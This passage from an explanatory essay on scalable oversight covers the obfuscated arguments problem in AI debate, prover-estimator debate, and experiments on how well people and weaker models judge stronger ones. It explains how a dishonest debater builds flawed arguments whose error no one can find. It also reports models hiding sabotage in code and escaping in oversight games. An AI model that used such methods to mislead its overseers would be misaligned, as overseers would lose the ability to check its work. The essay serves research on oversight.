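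These rules helped with evasion and ambiguity, but not with arguments that neither debater fully understood. An argument stood unless the opponent could point to a flaw in it. Barnes ran into the problem while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. She believed it must in the absence of friction, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, that the water from one pipe would squirt further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but could not find the flaw.

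Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*, a December 2020 post. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false claim, with a flaw that neither debater can efficiently locate. They believed they could construct one for every physics question they had been studying. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the two replied that they had not tested this systematically, so the claim rests mostly on their own judgement.

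### How to build an obfuscated argument

The dishonest debater starts with the answer it has to defend and looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then supports both claims in the same way. After many repetitions, it either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

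Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic. Suppose the debater wants to defend a false claim, F. It picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false and that nobody can settle, such as "the digit of pi at position 10³⁰ is even". It then makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If the digit is even, claim 2 is false, because A is true and F is false. If the digit is odd, claim 1 is false. Claim 2 is then true, because logicians count "if A, then F" as true whenever A is false. So exactly one of the claims is false, and nobody knows which.

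The debater can split each claim again. To defend A, it picks another unsettled statement, B, and makes two claims. The first is that B implies A, and the second is that if B implies A, then A is true. Both claims are true if A is true, and exactly one is false if A is false. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 claims, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the only false one.

A judge would be suspicious of an argument about F that kept mentioning distant digits of pi. But in a physics debate, the subclaims can be about forces and pressures, which an honest debater would also discuss.

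### What the judge sees

The judge sees a long argument and two debaters who disagree about how likely it is to contain a flaw. The steps she checks are all correct if the argument is sound and almost all correct if it is obfuscated.

Suppose one step in 10,000 is false. An overseer who checks 59 random steps would usually expose an argument in which 5% of the steps are flawed, but she finds the only flaw in this one with probability

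59 / 10,000 ≈ 0.6%

If she began 50% confident that the argument was sound, and thought it otherwise had exactly one flaw, checking 59 steps and finding no flaw would raise her confidence to about 50.1%. To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, she would have to check 9,500 steps.

She could instead consider how sure she is of each step, but then she may reject sound arguments. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, she is 99% sure of each, and the steps are independent. The probability that all of them are true is

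0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To be 90% sure of an argument with about 100 independent steps, a judge would have to be about 99.9% sure of each step. Barnes and Christiano found a similar problem in honest arguments they had written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a final step, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

The figure of 37% depends on the steps being independent. If exactly one of the 100 steps is false and she has no idea which, she should still be 99% sure of each step, but the probability that they are all true is zero. If the only possible error is a single misunderstanding that would make every step false, that probability is 99%. So she can infer little about the conclusion from her confidence in each step until she knows how errors in the steps are connected.

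Barnes and Christiano looked for other ways to recognise obfuscated arguments. Such arguments are long and depend on every step, but the same is true of many honest ones. One honest argument about icebergs had more than 20 claims before a second branch reached a final step. An obfuscated argument also differs from the debater's real reason, if any, for believing the conclusion. But an honest debater may have reached its answer through trained intuition, and then it also has to construct a different argument for the judge.

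### Two arguments about RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. It is the product of two large primes, which nobody is known to have found. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether it has any prime factors other than itself.

The honest debater runs a primality test, a quick procedure that can show that a number is composite (has smaller factors) without finding any of its factors. The debater supports the test with a two-step proof: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite.

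The dishonest debater chooses a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater does not know which to attack. If it could always tell which part of a range contained a factor, it could find one in about a thousand halvings, but no known method can factor numbers of this kind quickly. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that one of the two steps in the honest proof must be wrong but that it cannot tell which.

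Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could point out that checking the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. The dishonest debater would probably have found any mistake in the proof, so its failure to find one is evidence that the proof is sound. The honest debater's failure to find a factor is not evidence that there is none. Judges could also learn to reject arguments that use this trick.

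Failing to find a flaw in an argument is good evidence that there is none only if the searcher usually finds the flaws that exist. For RSA-2048, decades of work on factoring give the judge some idea of how often such searches succeed. For an unfamiliar physics problem, the judge and the debaters may not know this. Barnes and Christiano note that people have believed incorrect proofs for years before anyone found the mistake.

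### Knowing more than one can show

Barnes and Christiano think the problem arises because experts know much more than they can demonstrate. An expert may be justified in being 90% confident of an answer, but Barnes and Christiano think she could far less often write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that supports the answer at 90% and that a layperson could check at every step. Her concepts let her reason briefly, and she may trust them because of long experience rather than any argument from simpler principles.

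An honest debater may have a good reason to distrust an obfuscated argument but be unable to convey that reason. When a reader of their post suggested holding a debate about whether the dishonest argument is obfuscated, they agreed that this was the obvious next step. But they feared that the honest debater might have only a feeling, from working on many physics problems, that this approach is messy.

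Barnes and Christiano's claim about experts is an impression from running debates, not a measurement, but it fits ordinary experience. A mechanic may recognise a failing bearing from its sound without being able to say what distinguishes it. A customer can still believe her because of her record, just as the overseer could act on the model's warnings of break-ins. Their claim therefore shows that demanding checkable steps excludes much of what experts are justified in believing, but not that laypeople must distrust experts.

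Before these experiments, Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify any claim supported by a step-by-step argument that people could understand, even if nobody could read all of it. They came to think that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find any flaw in it. Such an argument is either short enough to search or stays correct unless many steps are wrong. They believe that many important decisions cannot be justified this way.

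### "There is a flaw somewhere"

Unlike the model that noticed the fixture, which could identify the inference it attacked, a debater facing an obfuscated argument can say only that one of the steps is false. That claim is an undercutting defeater for the argument as a whole, because an argument that relies on a false step does not establish its conclusion, although the conclusion may be true for some other reason.

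In most of these debates, however, the honest debater infers from a rebutting defeater that there is a flaw. The primality test is a reason to think that RSA-2048 has smaller factors, so any argument that it has none contains a mistake. Barnes likewise inferred from the impossibility of perpetual motion that the argument from Bernoulli's principle was wrong. A judge who accepts the rebutting defeater can reject the conclusion without finding the flaw. If the judge does not accept it, being told that there is a flaw somewhere gives them no further reason to reject the conclusion.

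An overseer can also have reason to think an argument is flawed without having evidence against its conclusion. If 40% of a model's earlier 10,000-step arguments turned out to contain a false step, she has a reason to distrust the next one.

Pollock's rules handle such a defeater awkwardly. Suppose an argument has two steps and the judge learns that they are not both true. Given this information, the first step is a reason to think the second false, and vice versa. Each defeats the other, as when Jones and Smith disagree about the rain, so the judge is not justified in believing either. In an argument of 10,000 steps with one flaw, the judge would not be justified in believing any step, including the 9,999 true ones. It seems better to stay 99.99% confident in each step while giving the conclusion no credit, which requires probabilities that reflect how the steps are connected.

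A debater's report that an argument has a flaw no one can locate is little help to the judge. If she rejects every argument that draws such a report, a debater can block any long argument, and if she ignores all such reports, obfuscated arguments win. Treating the report as testimony does not help much either, because a debater who is trying to win will report a flaw whether or not the argument is sound.

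### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol in which the critic does not have to find the flaw. A prover makes the argument and splits it into parts. Its opponent, the estimator, only states how probable it thinks each part is. The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover receives a small reward if a random draw using that probability agrees with its answer.
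2. The prover bets that the estimator's probability was too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability, which can depend on how the earlier subclaims came out. The system uses these probabilities to draw "true" or "false" for each subclaim, and works out whether the claim follows.
4. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it bet on, and loses if the result differs in the other direction. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.
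5. The prover chooses a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and the same thing happens to that subclaim. In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw.

In the earlier form of debate, the critic chose which step to dispute, so the critic lost if it could not find the false step. Here the prover chooses, and it must show that the estimator erred in a particular direction.

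Suppose the prover defends a false claim with 100 subclaims, of which exactly one is false, and nobody knows which. Other evidence shows that the main claim is false, so the estimator gives it a probability of zero. The estimator gives each subclaim an overall probability of 99%, but correlates them so that exactly one comes out false in every draw. For instance, it gives the last subclaim a probability of zero if the other 99 have come out true. The main claim then fails in every draw, which matches its probability of zero. If the estimator had treated the subclaims as independent, they would all have come out true in 37% of draws, and the prover could have profited by betting that zero was too low.

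The prover now has to choose a subclaim. Since most of them are true, it might bet that 99% is too low. It gains 0.01 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.99 if it is false, so on average it gains

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

The estimator breaks even without locating the flaw. If the prover could locate it, the prover could profit by betting that 99% was too high for the false subclaim, but that bet would lead the judge to the flaw in the prover's own argument.

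Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this problem to code review. A reviewer may not be able to find a bug in a complicated change, but she can often tell which parts are likely to have one and ask for tests of those parts.

### What the theorem guarantees

The version of the paper from July 2026 corrects an error in the original main theorem. The theorem depends on how quickly mistakes about subclaims grow into mistakes about the claim they support. Suppose the estimator's overall probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth, which is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. The prover's way of splitting the claim is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

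error in the resulting probability of the claim ≤ ρ × ε

The original version required ρ to be below 1, so that errors shrank from one level to the next. The corrected version allows errors to grow, but its guarantee is weaker the faster they grow. Its ρ is the same as the sensitivity that Li and colleagues use. In their example of 66 supporting papers, ρ is about 3.9, so an estimator that is off by one percentage point on each paper can be off by at most about 3.9 points on the conclusion.

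The completeness result is about a prover who tells the truth. Suppose the prover can correctly answer the main question and every subclaim, and its argument is ρ-stable, with each condition failing on at most a fraction γ of questions. Let d be the number of rounds of splitting. Then the prover has a strategy that, on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions, earns an expected payoff of at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

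whatever the estimator does and however much computing power it has. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ in each round. An estimator that is wrong about the main claim must either contradict itself in a later round or face human judgement at the end, and what it loses then outweighs what it gained earlier.

The soundness result covers every prover, honest or not. For any strategy the prover uses, there is an estimator that needs only a limited amount of extra computation and keeps the prover's expected payoff, averaged over all questions, below

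Pr(the prover's answer is right) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

More computation for the estimator makes η smaller. This result holds even if the argument is unstable and no one can answer the subclaims. If ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, a prover that is always right and meets the conditions for completeness can earn at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. A prover that is right half the time can earn at most about 0.0020 plus η, so telling the truth earns more if η is small enough.

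The guarantee applies to payoffs averaged over many questions. It gives developers a reason to expect training to favour a truthful prover, but an overseer who watches a single debate about a software change cannot infer from the payoff that the change is safe.

The extra computation is also limited only when each claim has few subclaims. In the proof, it includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The estimator did well against 100 subclaims above only because its uncertainty was simple.

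The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. It constructs one by correcting an estimator's probabilities wherever the prover could tell them from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could carry out this procedure, because it needs the true answers. Developers would have to rely on ordinary training to produce a good enough estimator.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested debate between a prover and an estimator, using small language models of one to eight billion parameters. The models debated answers to questions about long passages, and stronger models stood in for the human judge. Training barely changed the prover, whose average reward stayed negative or near zero. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.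 Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can learn from them, not merely to scale, and they do not regard it as a refutation of the theory. But they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts as limitations, and their experiment cannot separate these possible causes. The experiment also did not test obfuscation, because it included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.

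### True claims that the protocol rejects

The estimator can defeat a false argument without finding the flaw, and it can defeat some true arguments the same way. In the earlier argument that a program is secure because none of its 300 modules has a flaw, for example, ρ is 300. Suppose the program is secure and the prover knows it, but the prover argues from the modules in a single round, under a protocol whose payoffs assume that ρ is at most 4.

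The estimator assigns zero probability to the program being secure, which denies the prover the initial reward of 1/16, or about 0.063, that it would have received from an accurate estimator. The estimator then gives each module a 1 in 300 chance of having a flaw, with the chances correlated so that exactly one module fails in every draw. These estimates are consistent with its first one, because the program is insecure in every draw. When the prover picks a module and the human judge confirms that it is sound, the estimator was wrong about that module by only 1/300. Its penalty is about 0.003, far less than the 0.063 it avoided giving the prover, so it benefits from rejecting a true claim.

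If one module has a flaw and nobody knows which, an honest estimator would give the same probabilities as it would for a secure program. The prover would pick a sound module 299 times out of 300, and the judge would then see the same debate as if the program were secure. A protocol that lets the estimator win when the program is flawed must therefore usually let it win when the program is secure.

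The designer could raise the protocol's ρ to 300. The estimator would then lose by lying about the secure program, but the prover's guaranteed payoff would fall to 1 in 90,000. η would have to be even smaller to stop an unreliable prover from earning as much, and that takes a great deal of computation. The prover could instead split the modules in half repeatedly, which reduces ρ to 2 at each split but takes nine splits. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows in proportion to ρᵈ, which is 300 for one round with 300 modules and 512 for nine splits. It might therefore be less work to have people judge every module.

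Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol cannot accurately judge some problems even when both debaters know the answer. They emphasise that stability affects only how useful the protocol is, because a false claim fails with or without stability. But rejecting a true claim can also be dangerous, for instance if the claim is that an update closes a security hole attackers are already using. Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the post announcing the protocol, but she did not think the work should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts.

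### Whether fragile arguments deserve suspicion

Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the stability requirement by saying that, for questions of uncertain judgement, an argument is inherently unreliable if tiny changes in the probability of one subclaim would alter its conclusion. Scientists who combine the results of many studies run a similar test by dropping each study in turn and checking whether the overall result changes. An analysis of thirty studies deserves less trust if removing just one of them would change the result.

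The defence works well when the judge is unsure of each step. If she is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps, she should doubt that all of them are true, and a protocol should not persuade her otherwise. Mathematical proofs are an exception, as they were for Li and colleagues' protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

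Some important claims belong to neither group. The security of the 300 modules depends on every module, but it may also depend on how administrators use the program, which nobody can fully formalise. The prover may still be confident of such a claim. If it is justified in being 99.999% confident of each of 10,000 independent steps, it can be about 90% confident that they are all true. A judge who can reach only 99% confidence in each step should give the same argument almost no weight. She is right to be suspicious because her ability to check the steps is limited, but the argument may be sound.

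The prover can sometimes make a fragile argument stable by adding evidence. If three independent tests of a module each give the wrong result 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that enough independent evidence for each claim can make an argument as stable as their theorem requires, but the protocol does not check that the evidence is independent. If the evidence is not independent, as when many papers analyse the same survey, adding more can make a false claim look well supported, and safety is no longer guaranteed.

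## How well judges do in experiments as the gap in ability grows

Critique and debate help an overseer only if she judges correctly once the models have shown her the important considerations. Since 2022, researchers have measured how often people and weaker models judge correctly in this situation. The researchers use questions they already know the answers to, so that they can count the judge's mistakes.

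### Flaws a model detects but does not explain

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary says that a story takes place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the kingdom is in a video game.

Paid reviewers looked for flaws in summaries. They could read the whole text and had no time limit, and some also saw up to eight critiques from the model. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted to mislead people. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. The critiques did not make reviewers much less discriminating, since the people who wrote the misleading summaries considered 73% of the reviewers' objections valid without critiques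 and 71% with them.

The critiques helped reviewers find real flaws they would have missed, though even with this help they missed more than half of the planted flaws. But everyone in the experiment could understand the flaws, and Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that the task is not very hard for people.

Saunders and colleagues also measured whether the model had information about flaws that it left out of its critiques. They had trained the same model to estimate whether an answer has a flaw and to describe the flaw, and they compared these abilities as follows:

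1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. To measure detection, the researchers keep the answer that the model rates as less likely to be flawed.
3. To measure explanation, the model criticises both answers, a person judges how serious each valid criticism is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious one.
4. They compare the quality of the answers that each method keeps.

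Always keeping the better of two answers would beat a fresh answer from the same model 75% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing blindly. If detection reached 65% and explanation 60%, the gap between them would be five percentage points.

The gap was positive for summaries and a logic puzzle, and negative for adding six-digit numbers and a set of reading questions. A negative gap is possible because a person discards the model's invalid critiques, while nobody corrects its ratings. For summaries, larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the gap stayed about the same size.

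A positive gap does not prove that the model has a specific objection it cannot express. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise a careless writer's style and predict a flaw without having found one. The style would then be higher-order evidence about the summary. An overseer could still use this evidence, so she should ask the model how likely an output is to be wrong as well as what is wrong with it. The models are from 2022, so the size of the gap is poor evidence about current models, but researchers can apply the same method to any model that both rates and criticises answers.

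### Debates about a story the judge has not read

The next experiments gave the judge less information than the debaters. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used difficult questions about science-fiction stories, and each question had one right answer and one wrong one. The debaters, mostly members of New York University's debate team, had read the story. The judge had not, and saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. Software marked genuine quotations so debaters could not pass off invented ones as real.

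Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions one adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. A judge would be right 50% of the time by always believing the adviser.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection but replaced the human debaters with language models. The main debater, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model chose the most persuasive.

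| Who argued and who judged | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People argued, people judged (Michael and colleagues) | near 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 argued, people judged (Michael and colleagues) | near 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo argued, people judged (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo argued, a model judged (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

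GPT-4 seems to have been a better adviser than a person only because it was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human advisers fooled judges 40% of the time.

Khan and colleagues also found that selecting for persuasiveness made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser, which matters more now that models have become more persuasive. A likely reason for the difference is that a debater can quote the passage its opponent left out. In 52% of the mistakes that judges made with a human adviser, the adviser was dishonest and the judge failed to get the key evidence out of them.

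Michael and colleagues read the human debates in which the judge chose wrongly. They found that the honest debater had left out important evidence in 46% of these debates, and that the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater in 38%. A stronger debater might include the missing evidence, but judges would still overlook arguments unless they were more careful or the debater made the arguments harder to miss.

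### Missing information and weaker reasoning

In these experiments, the judge's main disadvantage was that it had not read the story. When Khan and colleagues gave their model judge the story, it answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, so it could do nearly all the necessary reasoning. Without the story, debate raised its accuracy from 48% to 76%, about 60% of the improvement that reading the story brought.

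This resembles the overseer who has not opened the test code. It is much less like the overseer who lacks the training to understand the memory fault, because a genuine quotation does not help someone who cannot tell what follows from it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their strong and weak models differed only in access to information. They also expect that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story.

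To test the effect of weaker reasoning, researchers have to show the judge everything the debaters see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro as debaters and four weaker or equally strong models as judges. In six of the nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so a weaker judge was at a disadvantage because of its ability. In the other three, the debaters saw an article that the judge couldn't see.

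Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. But consultancy is easy to beat when the adviser is wrong half the time, so Kenton and colleagues also had the judge answer alone. Debate beat this baseline when an article was hidden from the judge, though the judge did better still if it could read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate helped judges that were somewhat weaker than the debaters only slightly or not at all.

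Kenton and colleagues asked the same difficult science questions with and without an article that explained the answer. This holds the subject and difficulty constant, which is better than comparing questions about stories with questions about algebra. It still does not separate the two gaps completely, because the article also makes the debaters better informed.

A cleaner design would vary the judge's information and ability separately. Suppose a weak judge answers 50% of questions correctly without a text and 70% with it, while a strong judge answers 90% correctly with it. Missing information then accounts for 20 points of the gap between them, and weaker reasoning for the other 20. If debate raises the weak judge from 50% to 70%, it may only have supplied the missing information. If it raises a weak judge who already has the text from 70% to 80%, it has helped with the reasoning.

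*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) separates ability from tools in a similar way. Stronger models argue about school mathematics before a weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, and the researchers test them with and without a calculator. The calculator corrects a debater's arithmetic but doesn't make it better at deciding which calculations to do.

In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, which also had no hidden text, Haiku 4.5 was a useful reviewer on difficult science questions but not on a harder set. Kenton and colleagues' caution about judges that are "not too weak" seems to apply to newer models too.

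### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges of the science-fiction debates began with almost no opinion about the answer. An overseer usually has one, and it may be wrong.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with differing beliefs about COVID-19 judge factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 sessions of debate between AI systems, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 sessions with a single AI adviser. People with an adviser often became more confident when it agreed with them, whether or not they were right, and resisted its advice when it disagreed.

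The most recent of these experiments uses much stronger debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half of the judges began with a false belief about the subject, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. The judges chose between two claims, read a debate of three short turns per side, and chose again. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from.

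| Judge and kind of help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate and a weighted group vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The improvement for people is encouraging, but it is partly a recovery from an unusually bad start. With two claims to choose from, a person who stopped trusting a false belief and guessed would be right half of the time. The percentages for individual judges correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers out of 92, and 92 people guessing at random would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The result is therefore much better evidence that debate weakens false beliefs than that it enables people to identify the truth.

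Carro and colleagues afterwards asked judges about a related claim that nobody had debated. The judges improved here too, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

The model judges had less room to improve, since both were right about 85% of the time before the debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose and Sonnet 4's fell, though the fall was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues report that debate did not produce comparable gains in most of their other tests with models. They used general benchmarks to establish that the debaters were more capable, so the debaters may not have known much more than these judges about the ten subjects. According to Carro and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that debate without a hidden text helps only if the debaters classify answers better than the judge.

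Even with the hidden text removed, the experiment tested more than the human judges' reasoning. Someone who has never heard of supersonic airliners lacks a fact, and will understand it at once if she hears it from a source she trusts. The debaters could not prove their facts with verified quotations, so the judges had to decide whose testimony to believe.

### When checking mostly raises confidence

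In *Confirmation Bias*, presented at an AI conference in 2026, Recchia and colleagues tested people who knew that the model was usually right. This is closer to an overseer's real position than having an adviser who is wrong half the time. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions, each with two possible answers, about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes per question checking it online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

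Participants with the research questions were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. Both groups could have scored 75% by accepting every answer without doing any research.

After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. When GPT-4 answered incorrectly, experts judged only 39% of its research questions likely to help a non-expert, and some of those would have taken a long time to answer.

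Finding no contradiction does justify some extra confidence. Suppose 75% of answers are right, and 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If a person finds none, she should raise her confidence from 75% to 80%. If she finds one, she should lower it to 33%. For wrong answers, her confidence would then average

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 33% ≈ 66%

which is less than the 75% she started with. Someone who weighed her findings correctly would therefore lose confidence in wrong answers on average, even though she would usually fail to find the error. The participants gained confidence instead, so they must have overrated agreement with the model or missed the significance of some of what they found. They did raise their confidence less for wrong answers than for right ones, so their research was not useless.

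Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a model outscored both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, people who reached the right answer had sent the model fewer messages, an average of 4.5 rather than 5.6, and those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. If a person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right about 70% of the others, the pair will score 79% even if the person never catches a mistake by the model. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the message counts alone don't prove this explanation. But if it is right, the benefit will shrink as models learn the things that only people used to know.

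Kenton and colleagues found the same weakness in model judges. When a single adviser chose which answer to defend, the judge was as likely to accept a wrong choice as a right one, so its approval was no evidence that the answer was right. When the adviser faced an opponent, the judge rejected the adviser's wrong choices much more often but accepted its right ones slightly less often.

Debate has also made people's confidence more informative in some settings. When Khan and colleagues kept only the judgements in which human judges were at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges answered 94% of those correctly. An overseer could use her confidence to decide which outputs need further checks. It would be risky to rely on it when she feels almost certain, because Michael and colleagues' judges were right only 88% of the time in human debates when they reported at least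 95% confidence.

The experiments with hidden stories therefore show that debate extended what judges could evaluate, since people used evidence they did not have before and could tell fairly well when it had settled the question. A single adviser, or research that starts from the model's answer, has more often raised confidence without improving accuracy. There is much less evidence that debate helps when the judge has all the information but reasons less well than the debaters.

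### Rejecting an answer for the right reason

In all these accuracy figures, a judge counts as correct if she rejects a wrong answer, even for a bad reason. An overseer might reject a flawed software change because its comments are untidy and never notice that its tests are worthless. Her verdict would be right, but she would approve the next change with worthless tests if its comments were tidy.

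*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets that let researchers detect this. They cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, and contain long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or marked with their errors. Researchers can ask a judge what is wrong with a solution and compare the answer with the experts'.

Suppose a judge sees 100 flawed solutions and 100 sound ones. She rejects 80 of the flawed ones and 20 of the sound ones, so her accuracy is 80%. If she names the real error in only 45 of the 80 flawed solutions she rejects, the other 35 rejections may come from a habit, such as distrusting long solutions. A model could learn to exploit that habit by writing shorter solutions with the same errors.

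The annotations would also help explain why debate works less well on harder questions, if it does. Judges might find the arguments harder to follow, or debaters on both sides might make more false arguments because telling the truth no longer gives them much advantage. Either would lower the judge's accuracy, but only the second would mean that training on her verdicts teaches models to mislead her. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know whether the errors debaters point out are real.

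*FindTheFlaws* gives an example of how an honest debater can be at a disadvantage. A model has to say which word is most likely to come next in an unfinished document. It may have learned patterns that favour one word but be unable to describe them, while there is an obvious argument for a less likely word. Debate would then reward the less likely word because it is easier to defend.

Recchia and colleagues tested how well leading models criticised the solutions. Scores varied enough that a model that did poorly on one dataset could serve as the weaker judge of a better one. On some of the datasets, experts outperformed even the best models, which matters because researchers need a reliable way to check the stronger model's objections. As models improve, fewer questions will be hard for the stronger model, easy enough for experts to mark reliably, and too hard for the judge alone.

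### Estimates for larger gaps

Most of the experiments compare a few judges with a few debaters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had many pairs of language models play four games in which one model was the overseer and the other tried to defeat oversight. They then gave each model an Elo rating in each role.

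Elo ratings come from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10ᵈ), where d = (H − G) / 400

Equally rated players each win half of their games. An overseer whose rating in the game is 400 points lower than its opponent's wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then plotted these game ratings against the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies, which they used as a measure of general ability. They expect a model's skill at a game to stay flat until the model is able enough to play, then rise roughly in a straight line, and level off once the model plays as well as possible. They used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability.

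| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest estimated success rate, but it is only 1.7 points above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. An overseer acting at random in the other games would almost never win, so the figures do not show that debate is five times as effective as the monitoring in Wargames.

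How the ratings change with ability may be more informative. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, the overseer's rating rose faster with general ability than its opponent's, so raising both models' ability equally would favour the overseer. The reverse was true in Backdoor Code, where more capable models were more likely to write sabotage that worked and still passed the program's tests. Once they had done so, however, overseers caught it about as often as they caught weaker models' sabotage, so this game gives little evidence that a larger gap in ability made the defeater harder to see.

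The estimates also assume that developers cross the gap in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Smaller gaps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. Four stages that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed only about 66% of the time:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

For each game, Engels and colleagues used the number of stages that gave the best result. When the opponent had the advantage, a single stage was often best.

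The researchers tested single stages and calculated the rest by assuming that the stages were independent. That assumption would fail if the overseers in the chain shared a blind spot. The models were also told to deceive, and a model that training has made deceptive may behave differently.

Chatbot Arena ratings are an uncertain measure of the gap in ability because they depend on which replies people prefer. A model can gain points by reasoning better or by writing in a way that people like. Two systems rated 400 points above the same overseer could therefore differ greatly in how many flaws they can find that she cannot.
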